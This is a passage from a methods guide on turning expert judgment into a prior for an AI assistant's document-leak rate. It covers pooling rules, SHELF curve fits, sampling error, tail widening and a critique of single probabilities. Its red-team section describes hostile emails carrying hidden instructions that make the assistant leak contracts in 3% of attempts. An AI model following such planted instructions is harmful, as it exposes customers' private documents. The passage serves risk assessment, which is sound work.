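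If C gave a high upper quantile because C knows the new assistant can share whole folders, the disagreement is informative and the analyst should use the linear pool. Yu, Taylor and Meng warn in *Quantile-adaptive probabilistic forecast combining* that the pool can be too wide, and Howerton and colleagues cite a proof that pooling well-calibrated experts gives a well-calibrated result only if they all give the same distribution. But if the experts are as overconfident as most panels have been, some extra width is welcome.

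Two other rules can leave the most worried expert with little or no influence. *Trimming* drops the highest and lowest probabilities before averaging, which with three experts leaves only B's 2.6%. A *logarithmic pool* raises each expert's probability density to a power equal to that expert's weight, then multiplies the results. It puts the chance of a ratio above 10 at only 0.03%, because A's density there is so close to zero that it makes the product tiny despite the other two.

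Quantile averaging is the right way to interpolate between a panel's answers. If the panel has judged the failure rate in use for test results of 5 and 20 failures per 100,000, and the test finds 10, the analyst wants a distribution between the two the panel gave. A linear pool would mix them and could be wider than either. Cooke recommends averaging the quantiles here.

### One agreed curve with three different tails

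Suppose the experts meet in a SHELF workshop instead and agree on quartiles of 0.8, 1.6 and 3.2 for the ratio. The analyst still has to fit a distribution to them.

*Getting Started with SHELF*, a guide to the method's software, shows that if the analyst enters a lower limit, such as zero, the program also fits the lognormal, the gamma and the log-Student-t. The log-Student-t is a Student-t distribution on a logarithmic scale, where it resembles a bell curve in the middle but has much heavier tails. These are the results for the agreed quartiles.

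| Curve | Chance of a ratio above 10 | Chance of a ratio above 100 | 99% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamma | 0.9% | Effectively zero | 10 |
| Lognormal | 3.7% | 3 in 100,000 | 17 |
| Log-Student-t, 3 degrees of freedom | 6.8% | 1 in 100 | 98 |

The gamma curve misses the agreed median slightly, but the lognormal and log-Student-t curves match all three quartiles exactly, so the experts' answers give no reason to prefer one of these two over the other. However, the chance of a ratio above 100 is about 350 times higher under the log-Student-t. Under its 4% rule, the company would release the system if it used the lognormal but postpone release if it used the log-Student-t.

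The experts' judgments don't determine how heavy the log-Student-t's tails are either. That depends on the number of degrees of freedom, with lower numbers giving heavier tails. According to R Documentation's *Fit distributions to elicited probabilities*, the program uses 3 unless the analyst chooses another number. The analyst can also exclude the log-Student-t when the program picks the best-fitting curve.

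Averages are even more sensitive to the tail. The mean ratio is 2.7 with the lognormal but infinite with the log-Student-t. Since the assistant cannot fail on more than 100% of tasks, the analyst can cut the curve off at a ratio of 10,000, which brings the mean down to about 11. Cutting it off at 1,000, or one failure in 10 tasks, gives a mean of about 5. An expected cost calculated by multiplying the mean failure rate by the cost of a failure therefore depends largely on the choice of cut-off.

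To remedy this, the facilitator can show the group the last column of the table and ask whether the ratio with a 1 in 100 chance of being exceeded is closer to 17 or to 98. The experts may not answer well, but they can explain their reasoning, which the analyst cannot recover from the quartiles.

Past ratios weakly favour the heavier-tailed log-Student-t over the lognormal. One of OpenAI's 20 published ratios for GPT-5.4 was 21. The chance that at least one of 20 independent ratios would be that high is 12% under the lognormal and 49% under the log-Student-t. This evidence is weak because the ratios all come from a single release of another company's product.

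### The test count has its own error

The company found 6 failures, but another 60,000 tasks might have produced 4 or 9. The standard calculation, with the same half-failure correction that Williams and colleagues used, gives a 90% interval of 4.9 to 18.6 failures per 100,000 tasks for the underlying test rate.

Before adding this uncertainty, the analyst must check what the experts were judging. If they compared the rate in use with the measured 10 per 100,000, their ranges should already allow for luck in the test, and adding it again would count it twice. If they compared it with the rate that an endlessly long test would find, the analyst needs to add it. Suppose that the organiser asked the second question, and that the luck of the test has no bearing on the ratio. The uncertainties then combine on a logarithmic scale as

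total σ² = σ² of the ratio + σ² of the test rate.

For the lognormal from the workshop, the variance of the log failure rate in use is 1.06 + 0.17, or 1.22 when the unrounded terms are added. The resulting prior for the failure rate in use has 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles of about 2.6, 16 and 98 per 100,000. The table below gives the same calculation for the other methods.

| Method | Chance of a ratio above 10 | Chance of more than 100 failures per 100,000 in use |
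|---|---|---|
| Average of log quantiles | 1.9% | 2.8% |
| SHELF, lognormal | 3.7% | 4.8% |
| Linear pool, equal weights | 5.0% | 5.7% |
| Linear pool, performance weights | 5.7% | 6.7% |
| SHELF, log-Student-t | 6.8% | 7.6% |

Including the test's sampling error raises the SHELF lognormal's figure from 3.7% to above the 4% limit, so an analyst who left it out would have advised the company to release the system. But sampling error makes up only about 14% of the total variance. A test ten times as long would bring the figure almost back to 3.7%.

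### What a red-team result can add

The company's red team also wrote 400 hostile prompts, such as emails with hidden instructions to forward a contract. The assistant leaked a document in 12 cases, a rate of 3%, or 3,000 per 100,000. Multiplying this rate by the agreed median ratio of 1.6 would give 4,800 failures per 100,000 tasks, but this is not a valid estimate because the experts judged that ratio for ordinary tasks, not hostile prompts.

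The red-team result needs a different question, about how much of the traffic will be hostile. If h is that share,

failure rate from attacks = h × failure rate on hostile prompts.

If 1 task in 10,000 is hostile, attacks add 0.0001 × 3% = 0.3 failures per 100,000 tasks. If 1 in 100 is hostile, they add 30, three times the rate in the ordinary test.

Uncertainty about the hostile share matters far more than uncertainty about the 3% failure rate. With 12 failures in 400 attempts, the failure rate on such prompts is probably between 2% and 5%. An expert on email fraud might give the hostile share a median of 1 in 10,000 and a 90% interval from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000. If we fit a lognormal curve to these estimates, the contribution from attacks has a median of 0.3 per 100,000 but a mean of 0.8, because the share could be far above its median. The company could narrow this range by searching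 the previous version's logs for attacks, which would help more than testing another 400 prompts.

A fair sample of ordinary traffic already includes some attacks, but too few to measure their failure rate. If 1 in 10,000 tasks is hostile, the company's 60,000 test tasks would contain about six hostile ones, with an expected 0.18 failures among them. The analyst should remove any identifiable hostile tasks from the ordinary count and estimate the two parts separately, so that no failure is counted twice.

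The red team's prompts may not resemble real attacks either. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) compared two public collections of harmful requests with 9,089 real queries to chatbots. The collections' prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. Because attacks are a tiny part of real traffic, this does not show that the prompts differ from real attacks. Testing that would require a large public collection of real attacks, and the paper's authors know of none.

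Small changes in wording matter too. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes an experiment in which a language model rewrote harmful queries 25 times while keeping their meaning. The chance of a harmful reply sometimes changed by several orders of magnitude. The 3% therefore depends partly on how the red team happened to phrase its prompts. Experts who know how criminals write could estimate a second deployment ratio for hostile prompts only.

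A model's failure rate also depends on what counts as a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) compared models on 90 prompts, with 9,000 replies from each model. GPT-OSS produced gibberish in 6.1% of replies. Gemma produced almost none but failed to refuse in 14.1%. The gap between their failure rates therefore depends on whether gibberish counts as a failure. Rates from the red team and the ordinary test can be added only if both use the same definition.

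The paper also estimates the expected number of failures by multiplying the failure rate by the number of requests. At 5 million tasks a month, a rate of 0.3 per 100,000 gives 15 leaks from attacks, and 16 per 100,000 gives 800 from ordinary use. The paper calls this a first approximation because it assumes independent requests and fixed conditions. Attackers violate both assumptions, since someone who fails will try again. Even if each attempt has an independent 3% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds is 46%. For a leak that would ruin a customer, the company should also ask how many determined attackers to expect.

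### Making the tail heavier, and what it costs

Experts' tails are usually too thin. The simplest of several ways to thicken them is to widen the fitted distribution. Suppose the group's past record suggests that its 50% intervals contain the truth only 40% of the time. The analyst can then treat the agreed quartiles of 0.8 and 3.2 as the ends of a 40% interval, which raises the probability of a ratio above 10 from 3.7% to 8.3%.

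This widens the distribution in both directions, so the chance of a ratio below 0.3 also doubles, from 5% to 10%, although nobody had suggested that the assistant might be that much safer in use. Widening only the answers of experts who need it is fairer. Five of A's ten intervals missed the true value, so the analyst could treat A's 90% interval as a 50% interval. But this raises the tail probability of the equally weighted pool only from 5.0% to 5.5%, because most of that tail comes from C.

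A second remedy is to mix the agreed distribution with a very broad one:

p(x) = 0.9 × agreed distribution + 0.1 × broad distribution.

If the broad part of the mixture is a lognormal with the same median and a 90% interval from 1/100 of the median to 100 times the median, the chance of a ratio above 10 becomes 5.9%. The chance of a ratio above 100 rises from 0.003% to 0.7%. The middle of the distribution barely changes, so using a mixture is better than widening the distribution when the experts know the ordinary case well but may have misunderstood something basic.

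The company can also learn from the result by updating the mixture's weights. If the ratio turned out to be 20, the weight on the broad distribution would rise from 10% to 36%, and the company could start with that weight for its next release.

However, somebody has to choose the 10%, and no calibration exercise of normal size can show whether it should have been 2% or 20%. With 20%, the chance of a ratio above 10 would be 8.1%. The mean is more sensitive to this choice. Even with failure rates capped at 100%, the mixture raises the mean ratio from 2.7 to about 7.5, and two-thirds of the new mean comes from a distribution that no expert proposed.

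The third remedy is a separate term for unforeseen failures. If the experts give a 4% chance that some cause missing from their discussion will by itself push the rate above 100 per 100,000, and this is independent of the rest, the total is

1 − (1 − 0.037) × (1 − 0.04) = 7.6%.

A manager can see the 4% and argue about it, whereas the same allowance would be hard to find inside a wider curve. But the analyst must distinguish an unforeseen cause from an unforeseen kind of failure. If a bug in calendar invitations makes the assistant leak documents, that is a new cause of the failure in question and belongs in its prior, while deleting files would be another kind of failure and need its own prior.

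Searching for new kinds of failure before release can limit the allowance, but only down to the lowest rate the search can detect. Williams and colleagues registered a prediction that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misbehaviour at or above about 3 per 100,000 replies, the lowest rate they expected to be able to detect. If a company's search has that sensitivity and finds nothing, the company still has no evidence against a new kind of failure that occurs in 1 per 100,000 replies.

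Analysts should not apply all these remedies at once. Together they would raise the estimated chance of exceeding the limit from 3.7% to about 14%, mostly because they allow for the same ignorance several times. Too much caution is also harmful, because a company that postpones every release will soon ignore its analyst.

When failures do limited harm, a small first release can resolve much of the disagreement about tails. If the true rate were 100 leaks per 100,000 tasks, the first 10,000 tasks would produce about ten leaks, with only a 3% chance of fewer than five. If the rate were 16 per 100,000, the chance of five or more would be only about 2%. The company could therefore release the assistant to a few customers and stop if it saw five leaks. This works only if those customers resemble the rest, and it doesn't help when a single failure would be a disaster.

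### An argument against giving one probability

The methods in this example turn everything the experts do not know into a probability. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) argues that this is often a mistake. Lohn, who works at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), is mainly concerned with catastrophes that have no track record.

The brief's main example is a six-sided die of which you have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. The chance of rolling a star could be anywhere from 1/6, if the unseen sides are all blank, to 4/6, if they all have stars. You might estimate it as 1/3, the share of stars among the sides you have seen. Lohn calls the 1/6 the *Belief* in a star, meaning the strength of the evidence for it, and the 4/6 its *Plausibility*, meaning what remains after subtracting the evidence against it. The gap between them is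 ignorance. If you had seen all six sides, Belief, Plausibility and probability would be the same.

Lohn proposes recording three numbers that add up to 1: certainty that the event will happen (C), certainty that it will not (N), and ignorance (I). The brief converts them to a probability with

p = C / (C + N),

which leaves ignorance out. A 5% chance that the assistant will exceed its limit could then stand for C = 0.05, N = 0.95 and I = 0, or for C = 0.005, N = 0.095 and I = 0.9. In the first case the experts have strong evidence that the assistant is safe. In the second they have hardly any evidence at all, and the Plausibility of exceeding the limit is 90.5%. A manager who hears only "5%" cannot tell which it is.

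Lohn would also ask how strong the evidence is that the event will happen, and how strong the evidence is that it will not. The brief suggests that some of the disagreement about AI risk may come from people using one word for different things. In one study, a worried group put the probability of extinction 250 times as high as a sceptical group did. Lohn shows that the two groups could in principle have had the same Belief and differed only in their evidence against extinction and their ignorance.

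The classic reply is that probability can already express ignorance. O'Hagan and Oakley (2004) argue that it is the only logical way to represent uncertainty, and that when experts' statements are imprecise, the analyst can quantify the imprecision too. In the die example, you could give a distribution for the number of stars. If each unseen side is equally likely to be starred or blank, the chances of one, two, three and four stars are 1/8, 3/8, 3/8 and 1/8. The probability of rolling a star then ranges from 1/6 to 4/6, matching Belief and Plausibility, and a few dozen rolls would narrow the distribution.

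A prior for a failure rate likewise separates the randomness of whether the next task will fail from ignorance about the rate, and the width of the distribution represents that ignorance. Lohn's criticism of single numbers is right, but most of it doesn't apply to a developer that elicits whole distributions.

Another objection is that the alternatives to probability lack a clear meaning. In *The anatomy of the squizzel*, Cooke (2004) recalls asking a colleague how many legs a squizzel has. The colleague replied that Cooke must first say what a squizzel is, and Cooke feels the same when asked for a "degree of possibility". Probability can be defined through choices. If an expert would rather win a prize when the ratio exceeds 10 than when a 20-sided die lands on 1, that expert's probability that the ratio exceeds 10 is above 5%. Cooke was mainly criticizing fuzzy sets and possibility theory,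 so the objection applies less directly to Lohn, who defines Belief through evidence and the reliability of witnesses. But it is still unclear what an expert with 0.5% Belief and 90.5% Plausibility should be willing to bet.

The rules for combining experts are a more serious weakness. Lohn works through an example in which two experts are 15% and 20% confident of a catastrophe. If both experts assign the rest of their confidence to "don't know", their combined Belief is 32%. If they assign it to "no catastrophe", one standard rule gives a Belief of 4.2% and another gives 3%, with a Plausibility of 32%. These rules assume that the experts bring independent evidence. For experts who have all read the same evidence, as a release panel has, Lohn suggests logarithmic pooling, the rule that let Expert A override the others. Lohn acknowledges that the variety of results is an important shortcoming.

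There is also no record of how accurate such judgments are. Lohn says the main reason for the change is to think and communicate more clearly about risk, not to be more accurate. That is a fair position on human extinction, because nobody can score a forecaster on it. But a failure rate becomes known within weeks, so an analyst can score experts' probabilities for it and learn which experts to trust.

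Lohn's stronger objection is that distributions impose a structure that the evidence rarely justifies. The SHELF group agreed on three quartiles, but the chance of a ratio above 10 ranged from 0.9% to 6.8% depending on the curve fitted to them. Reporting only "3.7%" would hide this variation. The analyst should give the company the whole range and say which assumption produces each end.

Cooke (2014), in *Deep and shallow uncertainty in messaging climate change*, complains that people often invoke "deep uncertainty" to avoid quantifying anything. Giving a range of probabilities avoids both this problem and false precision, and the company can still apply its 4% rule. If every defensible curve gives a probability below 4%, the company can release. If the curves fall on both sides of 4%, as they do here, the decision depends on the tail, and a small first release may be worthwhile.

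Lohn's two questions are worth asking in any case, because they take only a few minutes and bring out the experts' reasons. If asked for evidence that the assistant will exceed its limit, Expert C might point to the new folder-sharing feature, which the test tasks never used because the previous version did not have it. The company could then write a few thousand tasks that use the feature and run them before the experts debate their curves any further.
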